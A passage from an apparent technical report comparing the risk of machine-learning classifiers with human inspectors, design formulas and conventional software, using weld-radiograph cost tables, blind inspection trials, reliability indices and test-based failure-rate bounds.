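| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Recalculating from the stated inputs reproduces every figure to within £3, except the automated and hybrid costs in the porosity row, which should be about £2,153 and £2,032. The printed figures would fit a confusion matrix with 30 correctly classified porosity images instead of 37, but the total would then be 239 images, not the 246 given in the text. The error does not change the ranking for porous welds, where manual reading is still by far the cheapest.

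The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and the perfect inspector for every kind of defective weld. Nobody knows which welds are defective before inspection, so the operator has to choose one arrangement for the whole batch. The best choice depends on how many welds are sound.

On each sound weld, the hybrid saves £350 − £44 = £306 compared with the inspector. On a defective weld it costs more, by £2,091 for a crack, £1,433 for porosity and £1,475 for lack of penetration. If the three defects are equally common, the average is £1,666. The two arrangements cost the same when the share of sound welds, *p*, satisfies

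306 × *p* = 1,666 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 84.5%. Above that share the hybrid is cheaper, and below it the inspector is. Di Francesco and colleagues give the same threshold, along with 87.2% if every defect is a crack and 82.4% if every defect is porosity. With the corrected porosity costs, the threshold for an equal split falls to 83.8%, and for porosity alone to 79.4%.

With an equal split, full automation is never the cheapest option. The hybrid becomes cheaper than full automation once about 77% of welds are sound, but the inspector is still cheaper than both at that point.

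### What is more testing worth?

An operator who is unsure about the classifier can pay for more tests before choosing. Value of information is the amount by which the expected cost would fall if the operator could learn something first. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate it for each true state in three steps:

1. Find the cheapest arrangement on present knowledge. For welds lacking penetration, this is the inspector, at £3,350.
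2. Draw many possible sets of true error rates from the posterior, find the cheapest arrangement for each set, and average those costs.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

This gives the value of perfect information, which is what it would be worth to know the error rates exactly. Real tests leave some uncertainty, so this value is the most that further testing could be worth. It is zero for sound welds, because the hybrid would remain the best choice whatever the tests showed. It is highest for welds with lack of penetration, where the costs of the arrangements are closest relative to the uncertainty. The paper calculates a value of £5,107 for 100 radiographs of these welds.

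On a weld lacking penetration, automation saves the £350 reading fee, but a miss costs £94,500 more than a repair. Automation is therefore cheaper only if the classifier misses fewer than about 1 in 270 of these welds. Under the posterior, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the true miss rate is that low, and in those cases the average saving is about £170. Multiplying the two gives about £33 a radiograph, or £3,300 for 100.

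That is well short of the printed £5,107. Recalculation comes close to the printed figure only if the operator also learns the cost of a failure before choosing. Knowing this cost would help the operator choose, because automation is worthwhile at a higher miss rate when a failure costs £50,000 instead of £97,500. But testing a classifier cannot reveal what a rupture will cost, so £3,300 seems the better upper limit on what verification is worth.

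A modest test may be worth much less than that ceiling. The classifier made no errors on the 60 images of welds lacking penetration. Taken at face value, that record puts the cost of automation at £3,000 a weld, £350 less than the inspector. The results table gives £4,502 because the prior adds four imaginary images, of which the classifier gets three wrong, including one miss. With this prior, the classifier would need to get 271 test images right without an error before automation became cheaper than a perfect inspector. It has 60, so a further test of up to 210 images could not change the choice, even with a perfect score, and on its own would be worth nothing for this decision.

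Sixty images are too few to show a miss rate below 1 in 270, so the choice of prior can decide the result. The uniform prior treats an untested classifier as no better than guesswork. This may seem harsh, but it is not unreasonable, because a classifier that misses 1 defect in 50 would still get through 60 images without a miss about 30% of the time. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half an imaginary image to each count, which lowers the cost of automation to £3,774, still more than the inspector's. Automation becomes cheaper than the inspector only when the added count is below about 0.22 of an image.

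The paper also values information separately for each true state, then averages these values according to how common each state is. This in effect lets the operator choose a different arrangement for each kind of weld before anyone has looked at the welds, whereas in a real project the tests would inform one choice for the whole batch. At the 83.8% break-even point, where the inspector and the hybrid have equal expected costs, perfect knowledge of the error rates would be worth roughly £40 a weld, because one of the two would usually turn out to be clearly better. Averaging the separate values gives only £2 or £3. The separate figures therefore do not show that testing is most valuable to an operator whose mix of welds is near the break-even point.

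### An inspector who makes mistakes

Di Francesco and colleagues say that their method works equally well with realistic error rates for the inspector, but they do not supply any. Those rates have to be measured. Some inspection failures are also deliberate. According to HSE's *Radiograph duplication and falsification*, an inspector on one large boiler project noticed duplicated films, and an investigation then found large-scale falsification of weld images. Even without measured rates, the calculation can show how good an inspector would have to be for the paper's ranking to hold. The figures that follow use the paper's inputs but do not appear in it.

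Suppose the inspector misses a fraction *q* of welds lacking penetration. Each miss replaces a £3,000 repair with a £97,500 failure, so manual reading costs £3,350 + £94,500 × *q*. This equals the automated cost of £4,502 when *q* is 1.2%. For cracks, a miss adds £47,750, and the costs are equal when *q* is 3.8%. For porosity, using the corrected cost, they are equal when *q* is 14%.

To be worth the fee, the inspector has to miss a smaller share of defects than the classifier, which is expected to miss 1.6%, 4.4% and 16.3% in the three cases. An inspector who misses 1.4% of welds lacking penetration finds more of them than the classifier but still costs more overall.

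The next table gives the average cost of a defective weld when the three defects are equally common. The 5% miss rate is an illustration, and the inspector still makes no other errors.

| Arrangement | Perfect inspector | Inspector who misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | £1,850 | £4,375 |
| Automated | £3,270 | £3,270 |
| Hybrid | £3,433 | £5,717 |

With the 5% inspector, automation is cheaper than manual reading for both defective and sound welds, so it is cheaper whatever the proportion of each. The hybrid is cheaper than automation only if more than 98% of welds are sound. Automation, which was never the cheapest option with a perfect inspector, is now the cheapest for most projects.

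A much smaller miss rate can also change which option is cheapest. If 90% of welds are sound and the inspector is perfect, the expected cost per weld is £383 for the hybrid, £410 for automation and £500 for manual reading. Automation becomes cheaper than the hybrid once the inspector misses about 0.6% of defects.

The hybrid does poorly on cracked welds because it catches a crack only if the classifier flags the weld and the inspector then recognises the crack. The inspector never sees the welds that the classifier labels "no anomaly", so cannot correct its misses, but can wrongly overrule its correct warnings. If the classifier misses 4.4% of cracks, the inspector misses 3%, and their errors are independent, the hybrid misses about 7%, more than either would alone. If the two tend to miss the same cracks, the figure is lower, but it cannot fall below the classifier's 4.4%. The hybrid is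 cheapest on sound welds because the inspector can stop false alarms from becoming repairs.

### Which images, and how many sound ones?

Only 77 of the 246 test images (31%) show sound welds, whereas the hybrid is worth using only when at least about 84% of a project's welds are sound. This difference does not directly bias the error rates, because the calculation estimates each row of the confusion matrix separately and then applies the project's own mix of sound and defective welds. However, the false alarm rate, which matters most when nearly all welds are sound, is estimated from only 77 images. The imaginary images in the prior account for more than half of the £93 that automation costs on a sound weld. Based on the five recorded false alarms alone, that cost would be £39.

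The images are also crops from larger radiographs, with the defect pattern clearly outlined, according to *WeldVGG* (2025), a study of another network trained on the same collection. The inspector's £350 is the price for a whole radiograph. Suppose a radiograph of a sound weld divides into ten crops, and the classifier has a 6.5% chance of a false alarm on each, as in the test. If the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on about half of such radiographs. A calculation that combines costs per radiograph with error rates per crop needs to convert one to match the other, and the weld study does not do this.

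A larger test on the same collection would probably have favoured automation. *WeldVGG* used 2,443 held-out images, and the best of the ten trained versions of its network missed no defects and made only one error, confusing lack of penetration with cracking. If at least a few hundred of those images showed lack of penetration, as seems likely, the calculation of Di Francesco and colleagues would have put automation ahead of even a perfect inspector for that defect.

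*WeldVGG* also reports a test of its networks, trained only on this collection, on 120 crops from a different set of radiographs. Accuracy on the original collection was above 99.9%, but on the new images the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one figure with a maximum of 100%, averaged only about 64% across the four classes. Retraining with ten labelled examples of each class raised the *WeldVGG* network's score to about 83%.

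The Dirichlet posterior does not account for such a change. It describes uncertainty about the error rates on images like those in the test. Another thousand images from the same collection would narrow it without making it more relevant to a different X-ray machine. If the classifier missed 20% of each type of defect at a new site, and its false alarm rate stayed the same, the hybrid would be cheaper than a perfect inspector only if at least 97% of welds were sound.

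Di Francesco and colleagues checked for signs that their classifier uses the right features. They took a radiograph that it had correctly labelled as lacking penetration and adjusted the pixels until the label changed to "no anomaly". The visible changes were along the dark line where weld metal was missing, and maps of the pixels that most influenced the label highlighted the same line. This is some evidence that the classifier responds to the defect and not to a mark on the film, but it comes from one image and doesn't provide an error rate.

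### Does every missed defect cause a failure?

In the cost table, the operator incurs the cost of a failure every time a defective weld goes into service. According to the paper, the pressure vessel standard permits some porosity, depending on its dimensions, but never cracks or lack of fusion. Some missed pores would therefore do no harm, and some of the £500 repairs would be unnecessary even though the classifier was right. A pressure test or later inspection might reveal other missed defects.

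Counting the cost of a failure for every missed defect makes both arrangements with a classifier look worse against a perfect inspector. If only half of missed defects led to a failure, the hybrid's break-even point would fall from 83.8% sound welds to about 70%. If one in five did, it would fall to about 37%. If fewer than about one in ten did, the hybrid would cost less than a perfect inspector even in a batch with no sound welds. The probability that a missed defect causes a failure therefore matters at least as much as the classifier's accuracy, but the study does not estimate it separately.

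The study's average failure cost could, however, be too low. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the value of preventing one death as £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, nearly 14 times that average. If each major failure also killed one person, the average would rise to about £432,000 and the break-even point to 96%.

### Lowest cost and gross disproportion

Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk becomes ALARP when further verification costs more than the benefit it brings. The legal test of gross disproportion is stricter because it gives a pound of harm more weight than a pound of inspection fees, whereas choosing the arrangement with the lowest expected cost weighs them equally.

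The difference can reverse the decision. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 welds are sound, the rest are divided equally among the three defects, and the inspector is still perfect. Manual reading costs £500,000 for inspection and repairs, and no welds fail. The hybrid costs about £207,000 for inspection and repairs, but leaves about seven defects in service, with expected failure costs of £176,000. Its total is £383,000, so on cost alone it is better by £117,000.

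For an ALARP decision, the operator has to decide whether keeping the inspector on every weld is reasonably practicable. That would cost an extra £293,000 and prevent £176,000 of harm, a ratio of about 1.7. This is below all of HSE's rules of thumb, which range from 2 to 10, so the operator would have to keep the inspector even though the hybrid is cheaper. Weighting failures by 3 raises the hybrid's break-even point to about 94% sound welds, and weighting them by 10 raises it to about 98%.

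These figures treat the whole cost of a failure as harm to people, but some of it would be damage to the operator's own plant. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* deducts avoided plant damage from the cost of a safety measure instead of counting it as a safety benefit. If plant damage made up half the failure cost, the ratio would rise to about 2.3. The operator could then drop the inspector if the right factor was 2, but not if it was 3. The study does not separate plant damage from harm to people, so its figures cannot show whether the operator could drop the inspector.

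HSE also expects a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion changes when the inputs are varied, and warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an ALARP case by itself. An operator also may not use one to argue against established good practice unless the alternative is "demonstrated unequivocally to be at least as effective". If reading by a qualified inspector counts as good practice for these welds, the hybrid cannot meet that condition when compared with an inspector who never errs. Full automation might meet it when compared with a real inspector, but only if the operator has good evidence of how many defects that inspector misses.

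## How well is the risk of existing methods known?

Missed cracks rarely leave a record, so researchers measure inspectors' miss rates with blind trials, in which inspectors examine test pieces whose defects only the organisers know. Design codes and conventional software have no real equivalent, and the failure rates engineers quote for them depend more on calculation and judgement.

### Blind trials of inspectors

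In 1997 HSE began the Programme for the Assessment of NDT (non-destructive testing) in Industry (PANI). Bainbridge and McGrath (2001), in *Non-Destructive Testing*, describe its first trial. Twenty inspectors used manual ultrasonics, sliding a probe over the metal and watching a screen for echoes from flaws inside. They had 15 years' experience on average, and all held the same level of qualification. They examined five purpose-made pieces and a scrapped steam boiler, with access made as awkward as on a real site. The organisers then cut open the defects in the purpose-made pieces to check their true size.

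On a simple vessel weld, at least 19 of the 20 inspectors found each of the three defects. Results were much worse across the full range of shapes, which included nozzles and a tee joint. The best inspectors found 70% of the 20 defects that called for ultrasonics, and the worst found 30%. Together, the 16 inspectors who examined most of the pieces made 178 detections in 318 attempts, or 56%. They raised few false alarms.

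The inspectors also misjudged size. On Bainbridge and McGrath's fitted trend line, an inspector would record a defect 8 mm high as about 4.6 mm, and one 2 mm high as about 3.2 mm. If a large crack is recorded as small, an engineer may leave it in service.

Bainbridge and McGrath compare these results with earlier trials, and Bennecer (2018), in *Reliability of Manual Ultrasonic Testing*, gives figures for a Dutch trial (NIL) and for the third PANI project:

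| Trial | Task | Detection rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANI 1 | Simple vessel weld, three defects | 95–100% per defect | Bainbridge and McGrath |
| PANI 1 | Various shapes, 20 defects | 30–70% per inspector | Bainbridge and McGrath |
| PISC III, an international programme | Cracks 10–15 mm deep in a thick, simple weld | 67–96% | Bainbridge and McGrath |
| NIL | Welds, manual ultrasonics | 50% | Bennecer |
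| NIL | Welds, automated ultrasonics | 80% | Bennecer |
| PANI 3 | Typical test conditions | 52%, plus or minus 17 points | Bennecer |

In the weld calculation, full automation became cheaper than manual reading once the inspector's miss rate passed a threshold, which ranged from 1.2% to 14% depending on the defect type. Inspectors in the PANI trial missed 44% of defects, but that figure doesn't belong in the calculation because the trial included small defects in awkward places, whereas the classifier's test images showed clearly outlined ones. Bennecer also considers manual ultrasonics inherently harder than interpreting an image, since the inspector has to move the probe while watching the screen.

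The PANI figure could be too high or too low for everyday ultrasonic inspection. The difficult defects probably made the inspectors perform worse than they would on a routine job. But the organisers did not reproduce the noise and dirt of a real site, and people who know they are in a trial may take more care. Most of the defects were near or above the size that an American code for nuclear piping allows, so they were not trivial.

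The second PANI project tested whether better procedures and job-specific training would help. They more than doubled the detection rate in some difficult cases, according to *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge* (McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic, 2016). But the differences between individuals were much larger than those between the groups, according to *PANI*, a summary of the programme by the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT). The third project therefore compared inspectors' performance with their scores on ability and personality tests (Health and Safety Executive, *Programme for the assessment of NDT in industry. PANI 3*). Better inspectors tended to score higher on mechanical comprehension and lower on cautiousness and original thinking, McGrath and colleagues report.

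Inspectors differ so much that an industry average is a poor guide to how well one company's inspectors perform. A company considering a classifier would learn more by slipping test pieces with known defects into its inspectors' work.

### Detection by size of defect

A single detection rate also hides the effect of size. Engineers usually plot a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which shows how the chance of finding a defect rises as the defect gets larger. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, write a common form of the curve as

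POD(*x*) = Φ((*x* − *μ*) / *σ*)

Here *x* is the size of the defect, *μ* is the size that inspectors find half the time, and *σ* controls how gradually detection improves as defects get larger. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Engineers write *a*₉₀ for the size that inspectors find 90% of the time. Because a trial contains a limited number of defects, they often use the more cautious *a*₉₀/₉₅, the upper 95% confidence bound on *a*₉₀.

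Suppose *μ* is 2 mm and *σ* is 0.8 mm, which makes *a*₉₀ about 3 mm. The inspector then finds 11% of defects that are 1 mm deep, 50% at 2 mm, 89% at 3 mm and 99% at 4 mm. If a site has equal numbers of defects at these four depths, the inspector misses 38% of them. If 10% of the defects are 1 mm deep, 10% are 2 mm, 40% are 3 mm and 40% are 4 mm, the same inspector misses 18%. A company therefore cannot compare an inspector's miss rate from one site with a classifier's miss rate from another unless it knows the mix of defect depths at both.

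Two cracks of equal depth can return very different echoes, so size alone does not determine the chance of detection. Blind trials reported in the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Link between RI-ISI and inspection qualification* (2007) measured how the detection rate varied with the strength of the echo above the background noise or the recording level. People also apply POD curves too widely. The Health and Safety Executive's *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves* gives examples of curves measured on pipes being used for plates, and of curves for single-sided welds being used for double-sided welds.

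### Reading radiographs

There is less evidence about radiographs. Moran, Ramuhalli and colleagues reviewed the literature for the US nuclear regulator in *Replacement of Radiography with Ultrasonics for the Nondestructive Inspection of Welds* (2010). They concluded that results depend heavily on the individual, but found too few studies to quantify the effect. An earlier paper, *Modelling the radiography of thick section welds* (1999), cites an experiment in which readers varied little in their ability to detect large planar defects, such as cracks. The two findings are compatible if readers differ mainly on small or faint defects.

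Xia and colleagues ran their trial with simulated radiographs of welds, which are much cheaper than making real cracks. They placed 105 cracks of varying depth, width and position in the images, and five people examined the whole set twice, about a week apart. That produced 1,050 readings, but an analyst who treated them as readings of 1,050 different cracks would be far too confident in the result. The study's model instead divides the spread of the POD curve into four parts:

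*σ*²(total) = *σ*²(crack) + *σ*²(inspector) + *σ*²(pairing) + *σ*²(repeat)

The pairing term covers cracks that a particular inspector finds unusually hard, and the repeat term covers cases where an inspector gives different answers about the same crack. Differences between cracks contributed the most to the spread, but differences between inspectors were also appreciable.

Some cracks leave almost no trace on an X-ray image. Xia and colleagues explain that changing the angle between a tight crack and the X-ray beam by a few degrees can make an easily visible crack undetectable. A classifier given the same image would miss that crack too. If 10% of cracks leave no usable trace and the inspector misses 5% of the rest, the inspector misses 14.5% in total, but even a perfect classifier could remove only the 4.5 percentage points due to reading errors. A test set made up of images in which somebody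 has already seen and labelled the defect leaves out the invisible 10%. Comparing a classifier's miss rate on such images with an inspector's total miss rate therefore gives the classifier an unfair advantage.

### From the trial to the working day

Trials usually fix conditions that vary in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues first let their readers adjust the brightness and contrast of the images, and the readers missed far more cracks than when the readings were repeated with controlled display settings. The researchers left out the earlier results. This was reasonable for measuring the procedure, but the final figures would be too favourable for a site where inspectors choose their own settings.

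McGrath and colleagues report that in the PISC III trials, inspectors' detection rates under simulated industrial conditions varied from day to day and even between morning and afternoon. Much of the variation came from gaps in scanning and poor contact between probe and metal, and fatigue probably contributed. However, McGrath and colleagues also cite two experiments that did not confirm that noise or time pressure made inspection worse. In one, inspectors under pressure seem to have concentrated on the most important information.

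Qualifying an inspection method doesn't fully establish its risk either. At the North Anna nuclear plant in the United States in 2012, a qualified ultrasonic inspection missed five cracks in one weld. Two had already gone right through the metal, and workers found them only when machining the surface for an unrelated modification. Investigators blamed inadequate training and oversight.

*Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (Larouzee, Martin and Calmon, 2023) describes a French case in which inspectors radiographed a small weld in a nuclear plant three times between 2012 and 2015. Five qualified people made six readings and recorded no crack-like image. The weld leaked in 2016, and when experts looked at the films again they found an image 70 mm long. If each reading had a 20% chance of missing the image, independently of the others, all six would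 miss it about once in 16,000 times. The readers may have shared a cause of error. The investigation found that the inspection companies had never requested the original manufacturing films, which would have helped them recognise a new crack. This case is known because the weld leaked, so it can't be used to estimate how often such misses happen.

### Predicting human error

For many tasks there is no trial at all. An analyst who needs the probability that a control-room crew will respond too late to a rare emergency usually turns to human reliability analysis. Most versions start from a base error probability for that type of task and multiply it by factors for the working conditions:

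*p* = *p*₀ × *k*₁ × *k*₂ × …

For example, a base probability of 0.02 for a wrong diagnosis, doubled for fatigue and multiplied by 2.5 for poor equipment, gives 0.1. Good training or extra time would have a factor below 1.

Larouzee and colleagues applied one such method, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), to the reading of weld radiographs. They watched inspectors at two nuclear plants for two weeks, held 20 interviews and organised five group discussions with experts. They then divided the job into 60 small tasks, and the experts chose the most likely type of error for each. They also considered working conditions such as training, available time, equipment and the time of day.

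The results depend heavily on the inputs. The paper's base value for the probability of a wrong identification is 0.007, but its worked example uses 0.07. The example also gives a 1% chance of an error in opening the paper folder that holds the film. If all 60 tasks had a 1% chance of error and any error spoiled the reading, 45% of readings would go wrong. To get a believable figure, the analyst has to judge which errors matter and how many the inspector would notice and correct.

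A simpler version of CREAM gives only a range for the probability of error, which depends on how much control the person has over the situation. The range is 0.001 to 0.1 for "tactical" control and 0.01 to 0.5 for the less orderly "opportunistic" control. Larouzee and colleagues acknowledge that rating the working conditions is subjective. They also reject attempts to express human performance as the size of the largest defect an inspector might miss, which is how the industry usually describes the technical performance of an inspection.

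Researchers tested this kind of prediction in the International HRA Empirical Study, which used the Halden reactor project's simulator in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with a simulated steam generator tube rupture, and a later round used a loss of feedwater. Without seeing the results, teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. Their estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several were too low for the hardest actions. In a follow-up study at an American plant's simulator, several teams used the same method and still produced widely different estimates, so the choice of method explains only part of the disagreement.

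Even the simulator could provide only a rough check. If none of 14 crews fails at an action, the true probability of failure could be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. If half the crews fail, an estimate of 0.001 is clearly wrong, but if they all succeed, we can't tell from the simulator whether 0.001 is more accurate than 0.01. When a learned model is compared with a control-room crew, an estimate from human reliability analysis should therefore have a range of at least a factor of ten around it.

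### Design formulas

Engineers can test a formula for beam strength by loading real beams until they break. Model error is the measured strength divided by the predicted strength, so a value above 1 means the beam was stronger than the formula predicted. The average shows whether the formula is biased, and the spread shows how far it can be wrong for an individual beam.

For reinforced concrete beams that fail in shear (along a sloping crack near a support), the JCSS suggests that actual strength is on average 1.4 times the predicted strength, with a standard deviation equal to 25% of that average. The formula therefore underestimates strength on average, but with the usual lognormal distribution about 11% of beams would still be weaker than predicted. If the designer divides the predicted strength by a safety factor of 1.5, only about 0.2% of beams would be weaker than the design assumes,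 considering model error alone.

The tests may not represent the beams in use. Laboratories mostly test small beams because large ones are expensive. But deep concrete beams without shear reinforcement fail at a lower stress than shallow ones, so a formula fitted mainly to small beams can overestimate the strength of large ones. A neural network trained on the same tests could make the same error.

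To get from strength to a probability of failure, engineers add uncertainty about loads and materials, and usually express the result as a reliability index, *β*. In the simplest case, where strength and load both follow normal distributions,

*β* = (average strength − average load) / √(*σ*²(strength) + *σ*²(load))

and the probability of failure is Φ(−*β*). The basic Eurocode, EN 1990, sets a target of 3.8 for ordinary buildings over 50 years. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, or 1 in 14,000.

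Engineers calculate this figure from assumed distributions of strength and load, rather than by counting collapses. It depends on the extreme ends of those distributions, where there are few measurements, so a small change in the assumptions can alter it a great deal. Suppose a beam has an average strength of 200 units with a standard deviation of 20, and the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 17. The reliability index is then 3.8. If the standard deviation of the strength is really 25 and the average is unchanged, the index falls to 3.3 and the probability of failure is nearly seven times higher.

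The calculation also leaves out gross errors, such as a designer using the wrong load or a builder omitting reinforcement. Surveys generally attribute most structural failures to such mistakes, and EN 1990 warns that the index therefore need not indicate the actual frequency of failure. Other omitted factors make structures safer than the calculation suggests. Floors rarely carry their full design load, and a beam that reaches its limit can often pass some of its load to its neighbours, so one overloaded beam need not bring down a building. These omissions bias the calculated risk in opposite directions, and there is no general reason to expect them to cancel.

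The target of 3.8 is still useful for its main purpose, keeping designs consistent with one another. But if a neural network is to replace a strength formula, it is better to compare the average and spread of their model errors on the same set of beams tested to failure, and then run the same reliability calculation for each.

### Conventional software

A program fails when its inputs trigger a fault in it, rather than by wearing out, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur in use. This makes the rate hard to estimate by examining the program alone.

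The National Academies describe safety assessment for conventional systems as a sequence of steps that runs from hazard analysis through safety requirements, design and testing to maintenance and certification. The general standard for this work, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires a dangerous failure rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per hour, and level 4 requires between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million.

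Engineers can calculate the random failure rate of hardware from records of component failures. For software, the standard instead recommends development and checking techniques that become more demanding at higher levels. A program developed to level 3 has therefore been through the process for that level, but engineers may not have measured its failure rate. There is little published evidence of how much each technique reduces failures, so the real rate could be higher or lower than the level implies. Engineers rely on the process partly because they can rarely test software for long enough to demonstrate such low rates.

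Developers can also argue that software is proven in use, meaning that it has run for long enough, under similar conditions, without dangerous failures. Suppose 1,000 identical controllers have run continuously for four years, or about 35 million hours in total, and their users have reported no dangerous failures. Dividing 3 by the number of hours gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about 0.9 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, which is just inside the range for level 3.

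This argument works only if users reported every dangerous failure. If they reported only half, perhaps because restarting the controller solves the problem, the upper limit doubles to 1.7 per 10 million hours and the controller no longer qualifies for level 3. The version, settings and pattern of use must also be the same as in the recorded use. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked for years on Ariane 4. The new rocket's faster sideways motion produced a number that had never come up on Ariane 4 and was too large for part of the program to handle, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch.

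### What service records leave out

Accident records cover real people and equipment under real conditions, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose the level-crossing attendants in the earlier example missed obstructions that killed two people in ten years, in separate accidents. The best estimate is 0.2 deaths a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.7. Chance could therefore make the attendants look worse than they are, or much better, even over a decade.

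Near misses would provide more data, but staff often do not record them. If an attendant overlooks a car on the track and the driver moves it before a train arrives, there may be nothing to report. Drivers also leave many minor road crashes unreported. These missing reports make the estimated error rate too low, but they do not affect a count of deaths.

Hidden margins have a similar effect. If inspectors miss 5% of 10,000 defective welds, they leave 500 defects in service. If only 1 in 50 of those leaks, the operator will see ten leaks. Someone who treated leaks as a count of missed defects would put the miss rate at 0.1%, fifty times too low. The leaks do give a fair estimate of the harm that inspection currently allows, but that estimate would no longer hold if the operator reduced the margins, for example by raising the pressure or using the classifier to justify thinner welds.

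Records also do not show what inspectors contribute outside their job description. According to McGrath and colleagues, inspectors often have to plan the inspection, write the procedure, choose the equipment and make sure the surface is ready, as well as inspect the weld. Accident records for the whole plant include the benefit of this work but do not show where it came from. A human reliability analysis that covers only the listed tasks would miss this work and make the inspectors look less safe than they are.

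Inspection trials can also become outdated as baselines. The first PANI trial tested manual ultrasonics in the late 1990s, but companies have since bought more phased-array equipment, which steers the sound electronically and produces an image. Digital radiography has been replacing film, and in 2010 Moran and colleagues found no systematic, unbiased study of how that change affects inspectors' performance.

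## How can the risk of a learned model be estimated before it enters service?

A new learned model has no accident record, so engineers have to estimate its risk from tests, simulation and an analysis of what its errors would cause. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) puts this kind of probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges for the aviation, railway and car industries.

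### From test accuracy to risk

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right. Accuracy gives a harmless error the same weight as a fatal one. It also depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, which may differ from the mix in real use. To get from accuracy to risk, engineers sort the inputs into kinds, multiply four quantities for each kind, and add up the results:

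risk per input = Σ (share of inputs × error rate × probability that an error causes harm × severity)

The shares make up the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

Suppose a car maker has two models for reading traffic lights. Mistaking green for red makes the car stop for no reason, which occasionally leads to a minor rear-end collision. Mistaking red for green can send it into crossing traffic. The figures in this table are invented:

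| Kind of light | Lights per million | Errors by model A | Errors by model B | Chance that an error causes a crash | Average cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 600,000 | 600 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £5,000 |
| Red, ordinary light | 350,000 | 70 | 140 | 1 in 100 | £200,000 |
| Red, low sun behind it | 50,000 | 400 | 50 | 1 in 50 | £200,000 |

Model A makes 1,070 errors per million lights and model B makes 3,190, so A is more accurate (99.89% against 99.68%). But A causes 8.7 serious crashes and B causes 2.4. Including minor collisions, the expected cost is about £1.74 million for A and £0.50 million for B, so B carries less than a third of A's risk.

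The result depends on the operational profile, because A is better at reading red lights in ordinary conditions. If red lights with low sun behind them made up less than about 0.6% of all lights, and the overall share of red lights stayed the same, A would carry the lower risk. A developer who collected test images only on cloudy days would therefore choose the wrong model for a sunny city.

Nobody knows the profile exactly. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a perfect description impossible for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. The National Academies suggest judging a model over a range of possible profiles instead of one. If low-sun red lights could make up between 1% and 10% of the total, the cost ranges from £0.48 million to £3.32 million for model A and from £0.37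 million to £0.66 million for model B. Model B costs less at every share in this range, so the car maker can choose it without knowing the exact share.

The probability that an error causes harm depends on the rest of the system. Burton gives redundant calculations and plausibility checks as examples of safeguards that can catch a model's errors before they lead to an unsafe action. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, traced errors to harm for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They examined what would happen if data passing between the vehicle's parts were late, wrong or missing. A misclassified object, for instance, could lead to erratic navigation or a collision. They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to a particular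 accident.

If a collision happens only when the classifier misses a pipe and a separate sonar check also fails, engineers can multiply the two probabilities, provided the failures are independent. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sonar failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000 per encounter. Engineers can also calculate the miss rate from the collision rate the operator will accept. If that is 1 in a million encounters, the classifier may miss no more than 1 pipe in 10,000. Dong and colleagues propose basing the limit on how well human divers and remote operators perform, but warn that there may be too few records of their performance.

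*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that fault trees and similar hardware techniques are unsuitable for AI because they assume random failures, whereas software failures are systematic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) points out that systematic failures still occur at some rate, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Khlaaf's objection is strongest when the aim is to find causes. If developers knew only that model A misreads about 1 red light in 850, they could not tell that low sun was the cause. But an operator choosing between a model and an existing method needs the failure rate.

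### How low a failure rate can testing show?

Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this happening is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a run without failures would therefore have had less than a 5% chance. Engineers call 3/*n* the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

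The weld classifier made no errors on 60 images of welds lacking penetration, but its true miss rate could still be about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 270, the rate at which automation became cheaper than a perfect inspector, would take about 810 images without an error, which is manageable. Many existing methods, including manual inspection, fail often enough for a test of this size to be informative.

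Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far out of reach. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure:

| Copies running at once | Average time until the first failure, at one per billion hours | Failure-free time needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
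| 10,000 | 11 years | 34 years |

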